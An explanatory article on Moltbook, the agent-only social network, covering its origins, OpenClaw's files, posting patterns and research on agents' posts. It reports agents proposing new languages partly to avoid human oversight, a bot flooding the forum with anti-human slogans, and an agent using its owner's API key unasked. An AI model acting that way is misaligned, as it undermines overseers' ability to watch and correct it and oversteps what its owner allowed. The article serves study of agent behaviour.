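# Moltbook, the social network for AI agents launched in January 2026

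## What Moltbook was and how it came about

Moltbook is an internet forum for AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on a person's behalf. It opened in late January 2026. The layout follows Reddit's. Accounts post in topic communities called "submolts", after Reddit's subreddits, and other accounts comment on the posts and vote them up or down. Unusually, only agents may post, comment and vote, at least in principle, while people can read along. The homepage carried the line "Humans welcome to observe". Matt Schlicht, an entrepreneur, built the site in a few days, and Meta, the parent company of Facebook, bought it six weeks later.

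For about a week the site drew enormous attention because agents there seemed to be founding religions and complaining about the people they worked for. Readers almost immediately began arguing about how much of this came from the agents and how much from the people behind them. The answer affects whether Moltbook can be treated as evidence of how AI systems behave in groups.

### Agents, owners and OpenClaw

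A large language model is a program trained on a huge body of text to continue whatever text it receives. In a chatbot, the model responds to a person's message and then does nothing until the next one. An agent runs the same kind of model in a loop. The software gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web browser, an email account or the computer's command line. The model replies with a request to use one of them, and the software carries out the request and returns the result. The model then picks the next step, and the loop repeats until the task is finished. Most agents can also write files and read them later, so they can keep notes from one day to the next.

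An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out using tools and stored files. Its owner is the person who runs it and vouches for its Moltbook account.

Most Moltbook agents ran on OpenClaw, a free, open-source personal assistant by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger. OpenClaw runs on the owner's computer and sends requests to an outside language model, such as Anthropic's Claude or one of OpenAI's GPT models. Running locally gives it direct access to files, as AP's *Meta to acquire Moltbook, the social network for AI agents* (2026) explains. It also connects to messaging apps like Discord and Signal, so an owner can text it from a phone. It stays on between messages, and a timer prompts it at intervals to look for things to do.

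Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, collected examples of what people did with it. One agent negotiated with several car dealers by email and got its owner a car. Another received a voice message, converted it to a standard audio format, found an API key for OpenAI's services (a secret string that lets software act as a given account), and used the key to have the message transcribed. A chatbot could only have explained how to transcribe it. According to the blogger Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, Steinberger's own assistant began answering voice messages before he had programmed it to.

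Owners extended the software with skills, which are bundles of written instructions and optional scripts that teach an agent a particular job. By the end of January they were sharing thousands of them, and agents joined Moltbook through a skill too. The same openness made the software risky. Willison, who follows AI security closely, had not dared to install it. Some owners bought a separate Mac mini to run it on so that a mistake could not ruin their main computer, but they still connected the software to their private email.

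The project changed its name so often that early writing about Moltbook can be hard to follow. Steinberger first published it on 24 November 2025 as Warelay. It became CLAWDIS in December and Clawdbot on 2 January 2026, a pun on Claude that brought trademark complaints from Anthropic. On 27 January Steinberger renamed it Moltbot, in keeping with the project's lobster theme (lobsters molt), and three days later OpenClaw, because Moltbot "never quite rolled off the tongue". The project remained popular despite the name changes. On the code-sharing site GitHub, it had over 114,000 stars, a rough measure of interest among programmers, on 30 January and 247,000 by 2 March.

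### The launch and the first weekend

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 or 28 January 2026 | Schlicht starts Moltbook |
| 30 January | Moltbot becomes OpenClaw |
| 31 January – 1 February | First viral weekend; the site goes offline for a security repair and restarts |
| 14 February | Steinberger announces a move to OpenAI |
| 10 March | Meta announces that it is buying Moltbook |
| 16 March | Expected first day at Meta for Moltbook's founders; press reports new terms of service |
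| May | Press reports that Meta is building an OpenClaw-like assistant |
| 6 October | End of the latest large count of activity; the site is still running |

Accounts of the launch differ by a day. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) dates the site's creation to 27 January. In Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, Casey Newton writes that Schlicht began work on Wednesday the 28th. A start before the 27th seems unlikely, because the name plays on Moltbot and Facebook, and Steinberger adopted "Moltbot" only that day.

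Schlicht bought a new Mac mini, installed OpenClaw on it and named the agent Clawd Clawderberg, in tribute to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Schlicht then described to the agent a Reddit-like network to which only agents could post directly, and the agent programmed it. Cyprus Mail's *Meta acquires AI agent social network Moltbook* (2026) repeats Schlicht's remark that he "didn't write one line of code" for the site. He has championed this way of working, known as vibe coding.

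Moltbook grew very fast, though registered agents far outnumbered active ones. On 30 January the homepage listed 32,912 agents, 3,130 posts and 22,046 comments. By 2 February it claimed 1.5 million agents, while Platformer reported about 124,000 posts in nearly 15,000 submolts. On both dates there was fewer than one post for every ten registered agents, so at least nine in ten had never written a post. The security firm Wiz traced the 1.5 million accounts to roughly 17,000 people, Fortune (2026) reported. *Form Without Function* (2026), an analysis of forty days of activity, reports that the number of accounts active each day rose from about 200 at the start to over 15,000 in early February.

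Moltbook drew a lot of agents in less than a week. At 3:30 one morning, Alexander watched several new submolts appear every minute, and soon had to stop browsing because the site had become too slow for a person to use. Screenshots of the strangest posts spread across X, though some were fake. A cryptocurrency token called MOLT, which had appeared alongside the site, rose by more than 1,800% in 24 hours. On 31 January, news broke that Moltbook's database was open and that anyone could take control of any agent's account. The site went offline for repairs and came back after every agent's API key had been reset.

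### Meta's purchase and the site since then

OpenAI moved first, pursuing the software rather than the forum. On 14 February, Steinberger announced that he was joining the company, where its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would "drive the next generation of personal agents". A new non-profit foundation took over OpenClaw, which stayed open source and reached version 2.0 on 30 August.

On 10 March, Meta said it had agreed to acquire Moltbook, as Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026) reported. It did not disclose the price. Schlicht and the site's co-founder, Ben Parr, were to start on 16 March at Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI division under Alexandr Wang. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* quotes a Meta spokesperson who praised the founders' way of "connecting agents through an always-on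 directory", a reason that had little to do with the site's posts. Meta presumably had in mind a standing register in which one person's agent can find another's, which would be useful to own if agents are going to book, buy and negotiate for people.

According to Particle.news' *Meta Acquires Moltbook, the AI‑Agent Social Network, Bringing Founders to Superintelligence Labs*, an internal Meta post said that existing users could keep using Moltbook for now, but hinted that this might not last. Within days the site had new terms of service that made owners fully responsible for their agents' actions, set a minimum age of 13 and stated that "AI agents are not granted legal rights", Digital Today reported, citing a Business Insider story of 16 March. Users also reported that Meta had cancelled every API key, so owners had to accept the new terms before their agents could post again.

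It is harder to trace what Meta has done with the team. In May, The Information reported that Meta was developing an assistant internally named Hatch. According to MediaPost's *Meta Reportedly Developing Agentic Assistant For Social Media Users*, Hatch would run on Muse Spark, a model from Superintelligence Labs, which Schlicht and Parr had joined, and internal testing was due to finish by the end of June. Gizmodo's *Meta Reportedly Building OpenClaw-Like Agent Called Hatch* reports that Meta had earlier tried to buy OpenClaw and was training Hatch on closed imitations of sites such as Reddit and Etsy. These reports are consistent with Meta wanting its own OpenClaw, but it is unclear what part, if any, the Moltbook founders play in the project.

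Moltbook remained open, and on 6 June its homepage listed 2,895,874 registered agents, of which 206,839 had a verified human owner. The most complete data on its activity come from De Marzo and colleagues, who collected 4,189,979 posts and 19,617,496 comments by 184,909 agents between the launch and 6 October. About half of the comments were on 33,578 posts that spam bots had flooded. Excluding those posts, the number of agents active each week peaked near 124,000 during the launch, then fell to less than a tenth of that. By October only a few dozen new agents were becoming active each day, but the site still received about 10,000 posts a day, or more than five a week for each active agent.

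Most of the early agents left quickly. Of the 53,809 agents in *Form Without Function* that passed a minimum level of activity, 92.7% had stopped before the forty days were up. The largest group stopped around 1 and 2 February, when publicity was at its height. The exact share is uncertain because the data set probably misses some accounts. It contains 120,852 agents, slightly fewer than De Marzo and colleagues found in the peak week alone, but both data sets show the same trend. Measurements from the first two weeks therefore describe agents that had mostly gone by the middle of March.

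### Precedents, and what was new

Researchers had let language models interact with one another before Moltbook. In 2023, a team from Stanford and Google placed 25 agents in a simulated small town called Smallville and had each play a character. According to Platformer, some social dynamics appeared, but models then were more primitive and needed a lot of prompting.

The other precedent is closer to what people saw on Moltbook. Anthropic reported that two instances of Claude, left to talk freely, drift into discussing cosmic bliss. The same thing happened when Anthropic had one Claude-based agent run a vending machine and another supervise it. Staff sometimes woke to find that the two had chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". Many Moltbook agents ran on Claude, so the forum's many posts on consciousness and the nature of existence were roughly what one should have expected. Two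 instances of Claude talking freely are enough to produce this kind of discussion, so it doesn't take a society of agents to explain the posts.

Moltbook's novelty was its setting. One research team had designed Smallville's characters, its town and the things a character could do there, whereas Moltbook's agents came from thousands of owners who had each set one up for their own purposes. The agents' files still contained those purposes when they joined. For instance, one Indonesian-speaking owner's agent, which reminded the family of the five daily prayers and made mathematics animations, brought an Islamic perspective to a thread about moving from one language model to another. The agents also had real tools. An agent that read something on Moltbook might have access to its owner's email account, which no character in Smallville had. Moltbook was also public, so journalists, pranksters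 and advertisers could watch and join in. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called it the first agent ecology to combine "scale with the messiness of the real world".

*OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) compares the agents to software developers who visit the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow alongside their jobs. The agents did have other jobs, but they typically came to Moltbook because their owners sent them, whereas developers decide for themselves to visit Stack Overflow.

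The same messiness makes the evidence from Moltbook harder to interpret than the evidence from Smallville. The Stanford and Google team knew what instructions each Smallville character had received, but the instructions for Moltbook's agents were on thousands of private computers, where an outsider reading a post could not look them up. Alexander also noted that most of the agents were the same AI underneath, despite having different owners, and wondered why one would know a trick that another did not. If ten agents agreed in a thread, that could be ten owners' assistants reaching a shared view or one model answering the same question ten times.

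## How an agent joined, read and posted

Outsiders could not see what an owner had told an agent, but Moltbook's own instructions to agents were public, and every agent that joined in the usual way received them. These instructions account for much of the activity on the site, including how often agents visited and some of the topics they wrote about.

### Registration and claiming

An owner needed to send their agent only one message to start the process. On 30 January, the homepage gave owners a sentence to send, with a link to Moltbook's skill file (SKILL.md). OpenClaw can download files and run commands, so the agent could do most of the rest. The skill file, which Willison quoted at length, began with commands that created a folder on the owner's computer and saved four files in it, including the skill file itself, a checklist for regular visits and instructions for messaging. Other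 commands let the agent register, fetch posts, publish posts and comments, or create a submolt through the site's API, the interface through which other programs send it requests.

An agent registered with a single request, without a password or proof of identity. It received an API key, which it attached to later requests. A person with the key could send the same requests by hand. The agent also received a claim link and passed it to its owner, who posted a tweet to confirm ownership. By April, when *Form Without Function* described the process, owners also had to verify by email.

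The tweet tied an agent to an X account, which is weaker than tying it to a person. *Form Without Function* found 106,916 X accounts linked to agent profiles, only eight of which had claimed more than one agent, and concluded that Moltbook had no bot farms and almost 107,000 independent owners. That conclusion is too strong, because about 71% of those X accounts had a default picture and no biography, and the median account had no followers. Many may have belonged to people who rarely use X, but they also resemble accounts created to claim extra agents. The count of X accounts also doesn't contradict Wiz's estimate of 17,000 people behind 1.5 million Moltbook accounts, since Wiz counted registrations in early February and an agent could register without anyone claiming it.

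### The files behind a post

OpenClaw keeps an agent's settings in a folder of plain text files and inserts the files into the model's input on every turn. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), AGENTS.md has the general operating instructions; USER.md has the owner's name, time zone and personal notes; MEMORY.md has facts and decisions worth keeping; and HEARTBEAT.md has a short checklist of things to look at regularly. By default, OpenClaw truncates any file longer than 20,000 characters.

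The persona file, SOUL.md, sets the agent's character and tone. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026) quotes advice from OpenClaw's template for the file, such as "have opinions" and "private things stay private". An agent could therefore arrive on Moltbook with strong opinions even if its owner had never asked for any. According to *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026), OpenClaw relied on the model to interpret and respect the file, including the advice about privacy, and had no separate check to stop an action that went against it.

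*Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that none of these files had to state what content the agent preferred. If the owner left that out, the model chose among posts based on the rest of its input, such as the persona and recent work, and on tendencies it learned in training.

### Thirty minutes or four hours

OpenClaw wakes an agent with a timer called the heartbeat. At each interval, the software sends the model a fixed message in the slot normally used for the owner's messages. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026), a documentation page dated 9 January, gives a default interval of 30 minutes. The message at that time contained instructions to read HEARTBEAT.md, consider outstanding tasks and sometimes check up on "your human" during the day. The heartbeat was meant for ordinary assistant work, such as noticing an urgent email.

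Moltbook's skill file added an item to that checklist. In the version Willison quoted on 30 January, an agent that had not checked Moltbook for at least four hours was supposed to download the site's latest visiting instructions, follow them and record the time. The file allowed for an "equivalent periodic task list", so agents running on other software could join.

Accounts of how often agents visited differ mostly because they describe two different settings. Schlicht said on 30 January that agents checked in about every 30 minutes, which was how often OpenClaw woke them. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) and *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) give about four hours, which was how long Moltbook asked agents to wait between visits. With both settings in force, an agent would wake 48 times a day but visit Moltbook at most six times.

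*Form Without Function* compared archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files and found that on 5 February the site shortened the wait between visits from four hours to 30 minutes. An agent could then visit on nearly every heartbeat. The four-hour figure therefore applies only to about the first nine days. This matters for Li's study, which uses the timing of posts up to 10 February to infer which agents people were directing.

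Even in those nine days, probably few agents kept exactly to the schedule. The 30-minute timer was code, but the four-hour wait was a written instruction that the model had to apply by comparing the current time with one it had saved earlier. Owners could also change the timer or switch it off. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* cites an analysis by Eziz in which posts did not reliably show the four-hour rhythm. Some irregularity would be expected even if agents visited on schedule, since they could read without posting.

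### One visit from start to finish

The table shows what an invented agent would do under the January instructions. The agent last checked Moltbook at 09:10, and its timer goes off on the hour and half hour.

| Time | New text in front of the model | What the model returns |
|---|---|---|
| 13:00 | The heartbeat message; the saved time of the last visit is 09:10 | A short reply that nothing needs attention, since four hours have not passed |
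| 13:30 | The heartbeat message again | A request to download Moltbook's visiting instructions |
| | The instructions: look at the feed, perhaps comment, perhaps post | A request for recent posts, with the API key attached |
| | A batch of posts by other agents | A comment on one of them, again with the key |
| | The site's confirmation that the comment is up | A request to save 13:30 as the time of the last visit |
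| | Confirmation that the file has changed | A short reply, which ends the visit |

At every row, the model's input also contains the persona file and the other settings files. New text is added at the end, so when the model writes its comment, its input is one long document containing the persona, the site's instructions and the other agents' posts. The model continues this document with either a request to publish something or a reply that ends the visit. No separate part of the software judges whether a post is interesting. From 25 February, agents also had to solve a small puzzle, meant to keep people out, before a new post became visible.

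The input usually also included the agent's earlier work for its owner. By default, OpenClaw runs heartbeats in the agent's main session, so the agent reads Moltbook in the same conversation it has been using to work for its owner. A later version of OpenClaw's documentation page *Heartbeat* gives the full history as around 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and describes a setting that starts each heartbeat in a fresh session, mainly to save money.

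Alexander's experiment in Astral Codex Ten suggests how that history could get into a post. He asked his agent to take part in Moltbook, and it commented on a post about the gap between sessions. When he asked whether the comment was sincere, the agent replied that it had related the question to its current job, debugging XML files for a mod of his, and that this instance of itself would end along with everything it knew about the job. As Alexander says, the explanation doesn't prove the comment was sincere, but it shows where the material came from. Two agents on the same model, reading the same post, could write different comments if one had spent the day on a mod and the other on a family's calendar.

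### How far agents followed the instructions

Agents downloaded the visiting instructions again on each visit, so Moltbook could change what thousands of them did by editing one file, as could anyone who took over the site. *Form Without Function* treats Moltbook's edits as natural experiments, comparing activity in the days before and after each one. It concludes that agents carry out steps on the checklist but ignore general encouragement elsewhere in the files, such as advice to upvote good posts.

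The best evidence for this comes from a rewrite of the checklist around 1 March. The new version included the rule "Do NOT post just because it's been a while", and posts fell by 48%, from 33,868 a day to 17,616. If the rule caused the fall, agents had written many of the earlier posts only because a timer had gone off and the checklist mentioned posting. However, posts had jumped from 12,176 a day to 31,629 after another change on 25 February, so part of the fall may have been that surge wearing off.

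Other results of the same rewrite fit the theory less well. The rewrite made replying to activity on one's own posts the first priority, but the share of threads in which the original author took part fell from 13.1% to 12.7%. It also added an explicit instruction to upvote anything the agent enjoyed, but the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%. *Form Without Function* had only four days of data after the rewrite, and some agents may have needed longer to show a change. Still, if agents simply did whatever the checklist contained, putting replies first should have had some visible effect on them.

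Limits on new accounts appear to have had a much larger effect. From 8 February, an agent in its first 24 hours could make at most three posts and 20 comments and create one submolt. Average first-day activity dropped from 32.9 actions to 4.0. Almost all of the drop was in comments, which fell from about 29 per new agent to fewer than one. A cap of 20 can't produce an average that low on its own, so new agents after 8 February must have differed in some other way. One likely reason is that a few accounts had flooded the site with comments on 5 February, which would have raised the earlier average.

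### Memory and forgetting

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. An agent appears to remember because its software resends the earlier conversation and the files with each call. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when the conversation grows too long, the software replaces older parts with a summary. Anything the summary leaves out is lost unless the agent has saved it in a file.

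When Alexander surveyed Moltbook, its second-most-upvoted post was a complaint about this process. Writing in Chinese, the agent called its constant forgetting "embarrassing" and said it had registered a second Moltbook account after forgetting the first. It listed its ways of coping and asked whether other agents had better ones. The story is plausible, because an agent whose summary omitted the registration, and which had not saved its API key anywhere it would look, would have had no sign that it already had an account. If it then came across the joining instructions again, it would probably have registered again.

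Moltbook agents running on OpenClaw could keep information between sessions by writing to MEMORY.md, which the software included in the model's input on later turns. *Form Without Function* therefore overstates the case when it describes Moltbook agents as having no persistent memory across sessions. But the agents usually had no full record of what they had read. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* explains that memory files typically leave out complete browsing histories because these would take up too much of the model's limited input. An agent might know that it belonged to Moltbook and when it had last visited, but not which threads it had read.

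The site kept a better record, since an agent's old posts stayed under its name and the agent could look them up. But until the March rewrite, the checklist had no step for checking an agent's own posts for replies, so an agent that posted in the morning and had lost the details by the afternoon had no instruction to return to the thread.

### Suggested topics and "my human"

Moltbook also suggested what agents could write about. Li lists three suggestions from the skill file: "share something you helped your human with today", ask other agents for help with a difficult problem, and start a discussion about what life is like for an AI. The instructions also encouraged agents to "be the friend who shows up". So when agents joined, they received suggestions for several kinds of post that readers took as signs of a spontaneous agent culture, such as stories about owners and reflections on life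 as an AI.

Some agents called their owners "my human", a phrase many readers found affectionate or faintly sinister. In a post Willison quoted, one agent announced that its human had given it hands, meaning remote control of an Android phone, which it used to scroll through TikTok. Li found this way of referring to owners in 17.2% of material from before the site's shutdown at the end of January and in 4.4% after it came back. Li attributes the phrase to the platform's suggested topics, which include the words "your human", and the decline to a temporary disruption of those suggestions.

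The skill file can't be the only source of the phrase, because OpenClaw's heartbeat message already contained "your human" on 9 January, more than two weeks before Moltbook opened. An agent with default settings would have received that message every half hour, even if its owner had never heard of Moltbook. Changing "your human" to "my human" only requires a switch from second person to first, not any feeling about ownership.

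Li's explanation of the decline is also doubtful, because the mix of posts changed over the same period. In Li's figures, promotional posts rose from 20.1% to 28.0% after the restart, while casual social posts fell by almost 60%. An advertisement for a cryptocurrency doesn't usually need to mention the agent's owner, so the phrase would have become rarer even if every agent had kept reading the same suggestions.

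### Did the suggestions win votes?

Li then tested whether posts on the suggested topics did better than others. Of 226,938 posts made between the launch and 10 February, 5,585 (about 2.5%) matched the wording of a suggestion. Of these, 3,110 were about AI life, 1,720 asked for advice on a problem and 755 described helping an owner. Li compared them with the remaining 221,353 posts.

| Measure | Matching posts | Other posts |
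|---|---|---|
| Mean upvotes | 38.16 | 7.74 |
| Mean comments | 23.45 | 16.86 |
| Promotional content | 16.6% | 52.5% |

The matching posts received 4.9 times as many upvotes on average, but this overstates the difference between typical posts because a few very popular posts can raise an average a lot. In the forty-day data of *Form Without Function*, the median post had no upvotes and the highest had 7,858. Li also ran a rank test, which uses only the order of the posts, so a few enormous scores don't distort it. Its result implies that a randomly chosen matching post would get more upvotes than a randomly chosen other post about 63% of the time, counting ties as half, where 50% would mean no advantage.

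The suggestions may not have caused the gap in votes. Over half of the other posts were promotional, three times the share among the matching ones, so much of the gap could be due to advertisements getting fewer votes than everything else. A fairer comparison would have set the matching posts against non-promotional posts of similar length from the same days. The day matters because the site changed so quickly. According to *Form Without Function*, 90.1% of posts received a comment in the week before 5 February, and only 32.0% in the week after. If agents wrote more of the suggested kinds of post early on, as they did with "my human", those posts would have had an advantage unrelated to their topic.

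Li's matching method also relied on wording, so it could not show why an agent had written a post. An agent might have discussed AI life because its owner asked it to, or because models like Claude tend towards the subject anyway, and Li would still have counted the post as following the suggestion. Another agent might have followed the same suggestion in different words and ended up in the comparison group. Moltbook could have settled the question by giving a random half of new agents a skill file without the suggestions and comparing the votes.

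## What the agents wrote

Few posts matched the wording of Moltbook's own suggestions. Most of the others were duller than the posts that became famous: greetings, opinions, advertisements, bug reports and a lot of repetition. Several research teams downloaded the early posts in bulk, and their collections are the best guide to ordinary posts.

### The first twelve days

In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) collected 232,497 posts and 2,202,950 comments from 27 January to 7 February. They paged through the site's three public feeds to the end, then downloaded each post with its comments. The collection covers only the site's early days. By October, De Marzo and colleagues had counted about eighteen times as many posts.

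The data set may also have gaps, since Brach and colleagues list another with 760,000 posts up to 9 February, and their crawl could not capture posts that had already disappeared. Their spam filter removed only 46 of 2.66 million texts, so their figures still include advertisements and mass-repeated posts.

One submolt, called "general", held 157,977 of the posts, or 67.9%. The next largest were "introductions" with 5,715 and "crypto" with 3,082. The collection contains posts from 3,628 submolts. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans welcome to observe*, found 12,209 submolts by the end of January, and agents had created 6,985 of them in a single hour on the 30th. At least 8,500 of those submolts therefore have no posts in the twelve-day collection, so a submolt with a strange name may have been empty.

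Brach and colleagues sorted the posts by subject with BERTopic, a program that groups texts without a preset list of subjects. It turns each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then looks for dense clusters and prints the most distinctive words in each. A person reads those words and names the topic.

The program found more than 60 topics among posts longer than 50 characters. Brach and colleagues grouped the 16 most prominent into four families: cryptocurrency and finance, agents' identity and memory, philosophy and religion, and the running of the platform, including security, errors and how to get upvotes.

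Minting, the creation of new units of a cryptocurrency token, was probably the largest topic on Moltbook. It came first in the output of BERTopic, a topic-modelling tool that normally lists the largest cluster first. The topic's distinctive words included "mbc20" and "claw", which look like parts of a command that agents posted repeatedly. About 16% of the posts' embeddings (numerical representations of their text) were exact duplicates, which Brach and colleagues attribute to agents filling in templates. A fair amount of what agents posted was probably closer to transaction records than to discussion.

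### Mostly neutral

Brach and colleagues also measured the tone of the posts with two classifiers, programs trained to assign labels to text. The first rated 66.6% of posts neutral, 19.5% positive and 13.9% negative. The second, which chose the strongest of 28 emotions in each post, found no particular emotion in 72.8%, curiosity in 10.4% and approval in 3.2%. Fear was the strongest emotion in 258 posts and anger in 63 (0.03%). *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026), which sorted Moltbook posts into six themes, also describes a mostly neutral tone.

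Brach and colleagues favour alignment training as the explanation for the agents' tone, since developers reward models for being cooperative and avoiding hostility. As evidence, they note that the mix of tones hardly changed from one submolt to another, whereas on human sites the subject of a discussion usually predicts its tone.

This is plausible, but the figures don't show it directly. A classifier will also rate an advertisement, a block of code or a minting command as neutral, whatever training the model had. Brach and colleagues had a Reddit sample of the same size for a separate experiment but don't report its tone, so their paper doesn't show how much calmer Moltbook was than the site it copied.

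### Nine categories and one very bad hour

For Jiang and colleagues' study, two researchers read a random sample of 381 posts and agreed on nine types of content and five levels of toxicity. GPT-5.2 then used these categories to label 44,376 posts from before 1 February. On the sample, its labels matched the researchers' 91.86% of the time.

| Category | Share of posts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Socializing | 32.4% | An agent checks in "from the main session" and is happy to be there |
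| Viewpoint | 20.3% | Is a bug on Mars fixed while the patch is still travelling to Earth? |
| Technology | 11.8% | A report that Moltbook rejects comments sent with a valid API key |
| Identity | 11.1% | A new agent asks what others find weirdest about existing |
| Promotion | 10.0% | The launch of a parody website for agents |
| Economics | 9.0% | The launch of a token called CLAWS |
| Spam | 3.4% | "This is a test post from Anna" |
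| Politics | 1.4% | Praise for Olaf Scholz as a long-term strategist |
| Others | 0.6% | A countdown to a rugby league match in Las Vegas |

The toxicity labels seem to contradict the finding that anger was rare. Jiang and colleagues classed 73.0% of posts as safe, 8.4% as edgy, 10.4% as toxic (insults, harassment or hate speech), 6.7% as manipulative and 1.4% as malicious, such as scams. They counted 4,634 toxic posts, whereas Brach and colleagues found 63 angry posts in a collection five times the size.

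Most of the discrepancy comes from one hour. Of the 4,634 toxic posts, 3,987 appeared between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC on 31 January, when two-thirds of everything posted was harmful in some way. Without that hour, the toxic share falls from 10.4% to about 1.8%.

One agent probably caused the spike. An account called Hackerclaw published 4,535 nearly identical posts, a tenth of the whole collection, around slogans such as "AI Agents United – No more humans". They came less than ten seconds apart, although Moltbook's instructions allowed only one post every 30 minutes. Jiang and colleagues don't say when these posts appeared, but they would explain the spike much better than thousands of agents turning hostile together and then calming down. They would also fit the lack of anger, because an emotion classifier could easily rate a flat slogan as neutral while GPT-5.2 classified it as hatred of humans.

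Jiang and colleagues found that the harmful share of posts rose with the number of posts per hour (a correlation of 0.77), and they compare the agents to people who lose their individual judgement in a crowd. But a flood of hostile posts would raise both numbers even without a crowd effect. In busy hours without such a flood, harmful posts still averaged 9.85% of the total, compared with almost none in hours with ten posts or fewer, but those quiet hours mostly came in the first days, when a few dozen agents were introducing themselves.

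The hour of flooding also distorts the table, because it supplied a third of all Viewpoint posts. The differences between subjects are still informative, especially for subjects that received few posts from that hour. In Technology, 93.1% of posts were safe. Economics had the highest share of malicious posts, at 6.3%.

### From bug reports to the Claw Republic

Technical posts were often as plain as those on a programmers' forum. The agent that wrote the bug report in the table explained that its key worked for publishing posts but not comments, and suggested a fix. Another agent, quoted in The Common Reader's *Moltbook*, asked how others "handle newsletter digests for their humans". *What Software Engineering Looks Like to AI Agents?* (2026) sorted 4,707 technology posts into 12 themes. The largest, at 27.4%, was security and trust, a reasonable concern because agents install instructions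 written by strangers.

Memory loss was a favourite subject from the start. A Chinese-language post about forgetting drew about as many comments in Chinese as in English, plus one in Indonesian. Alexander noted in Astral Codex Ten that some models switched to Chinese to match the post, while others kept to their usual language.

Posts on consciousness often began from the same technical facts. An agent called Minou wrote that it had come online a few hours earlier, when its owner Magnus gave it a name, and that it was learning who it was from its configuration files. "No childhood, no gradual awakening", it wrote. An agent called Pith described being moved to Kimi, a Chinese language model, which it found "sharper, faster" and more literal. Alexander admired the post but could not tell whether Pith had compared its output before and after the move or repeated something a person had written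 about Kimi.

Agents wrote both affectionately and critically about their owners. The submolt "blesstheirhearts" collected indulgent stories about owners, while agents in "agentlegaladvice" wrote about theirs as opponents in a dispute. Some agents complained that they worked without pay, and one called DialecticalBot tried, with little success, to interest the others in Marxism. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* (2026), most agents were reluctant even to think of themselves as workers, and one wrote an essay called "Against The Labor Frame".

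The Claw Republic was the best known of several attempts by agents to form a government. An agent running on Claude created a submolt for it, announced the "first government & society of molts" and published a long manifesto. Alexander remembered doing the same when he first discovered social media, and he hoped the republic would succeed.

On 31 January an agent called Shellraiser declared itself king. A rival called KingMolt appeared within minutes, and each soon had its own cryptocurrency. Alexander saw a market value of $4.35 million quoted for Shellraiser's coin but assumed the figure was fake. Another post announced CLAWS, a token "celebrating our lobster-loving community", and ended with the signature of a computational biologist named Rishik, presumably the agent's owner.

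### Crustafarianism and Emergence

Moltbook's most famous product was a lobster religion. On 30 January an X user called rk wrote, in a post that ForkLog reproduces, "my ai agent built a religion while i slept". According to rk, the agent had only received access to Moltbook, and by morning it had designed a faith called Crustafarianism, written its theology, built a website and gathered 43 prophets. If this account is accurate, the religion started remarkably quickly, because only 217 agents had posted or created a submolt before 30 January.

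The founding agent called itself Memeothy and took the title of First Prophet. The first 64 agents to join became Prophets, who could add verses to a shared scripture. The verses were numbered from zero, as is common in programming, and many were about the Claw, a divine lobster-like presence. Alexander found the scripture vague and the religion more playful, and "a bit more, uh, fake", than others on the site.

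There were five tenets, although published versions of the list differ. RealClearReligion's *AI Agents Created Their Own Religion, Crustafarianism* (2026) gives three of them:

- "Memory is sacred", which means that an agent should record everything.
- "The shell is mutable", which means that change is good.
- "The congregation is the cache", which means that agents should learn in public.

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, wrote "context is consciousness" in a message to Moltbook that someone obtained from it. Context is the text a model can read as it writes.

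For an OpenClaw agent, the tenets are mostly good practical advice in religious language. An agent that writes everything down forgets less, and its model, persona file and tools can change from one day to the next. This may be one reason other agents took up the religion so readily. A prophet could write a verse about forgetting, which was also the subject of the most popular technical posts.

Emergence, the main rival, had less structure. Alexander treats it as a minimal form of Spiralism, a name for the quasi-religious writing that chatbots sometimes drift into during long conversations. Spiralist texts describe, in flowery language, a light of consciousness that rises from the void and awakens the AI. When a chatbot writes this way with a person, it often casts the person as the "Flamebearer" who helps the AI awaken. Agents on Moltbook produced the same material without a Flamebearer.

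An account called TokhyAgent spread Emergence by inviting the agents behind hundreds of posts to join. Followers of Emergence honoured Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, as a kind of ancestral hero. Memeothy proposed that the two faiths might be aspects of a single truth.

Both religions lasted through the first weekend, although agents dropped nearly all of the many projects they started on the site. Alexander put their followings in the tens or low hundreds, when about 12,700 agents had posted or created a submolt. rk insisted that Crustafarianism was "self organizing", but Alexander suspected that people had kept both religions going. In June, Hyde (2026) was still asking in *Prophet bots* whether agents could really have created a religion. The article included pictures from the church's website, one of which showed a lobster floating through space.

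Religious language was common enough to form one of the 16 prominent topics in the twelve-day collection, with "sacred", "church" and "covenant" among its distinctive words. Brach and colleagues identify this topic with Crustafarianism, but it probably also includes imitators and some advertising. One post that Jiang and colleagues labelled manipulative invited agents to join the Church of MEOWL and promised that "holders shall be spared", meaning owners of its coin, when Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films, took power.

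### Proposals for new languages

The posts that alarmed people most proposed that agents stop writing in English. *Emergent Languages in Populations of Language Model Agents* (Beltoft, Brach and colleagues, 2026) analyses more than 500 Moltbook posts proposing new languages and distinguishes two aims, saving tokens and avoiding human oversight.

The first aim is mundane, since companies charge for language models by the token and a compact notation would let an agent read and remember more for the same money. An agent trying to avoid oversight needs a notation that other agents can understand but people can't. The two kinds of notation can look alike, because a very compressed one is also hard for people to read.

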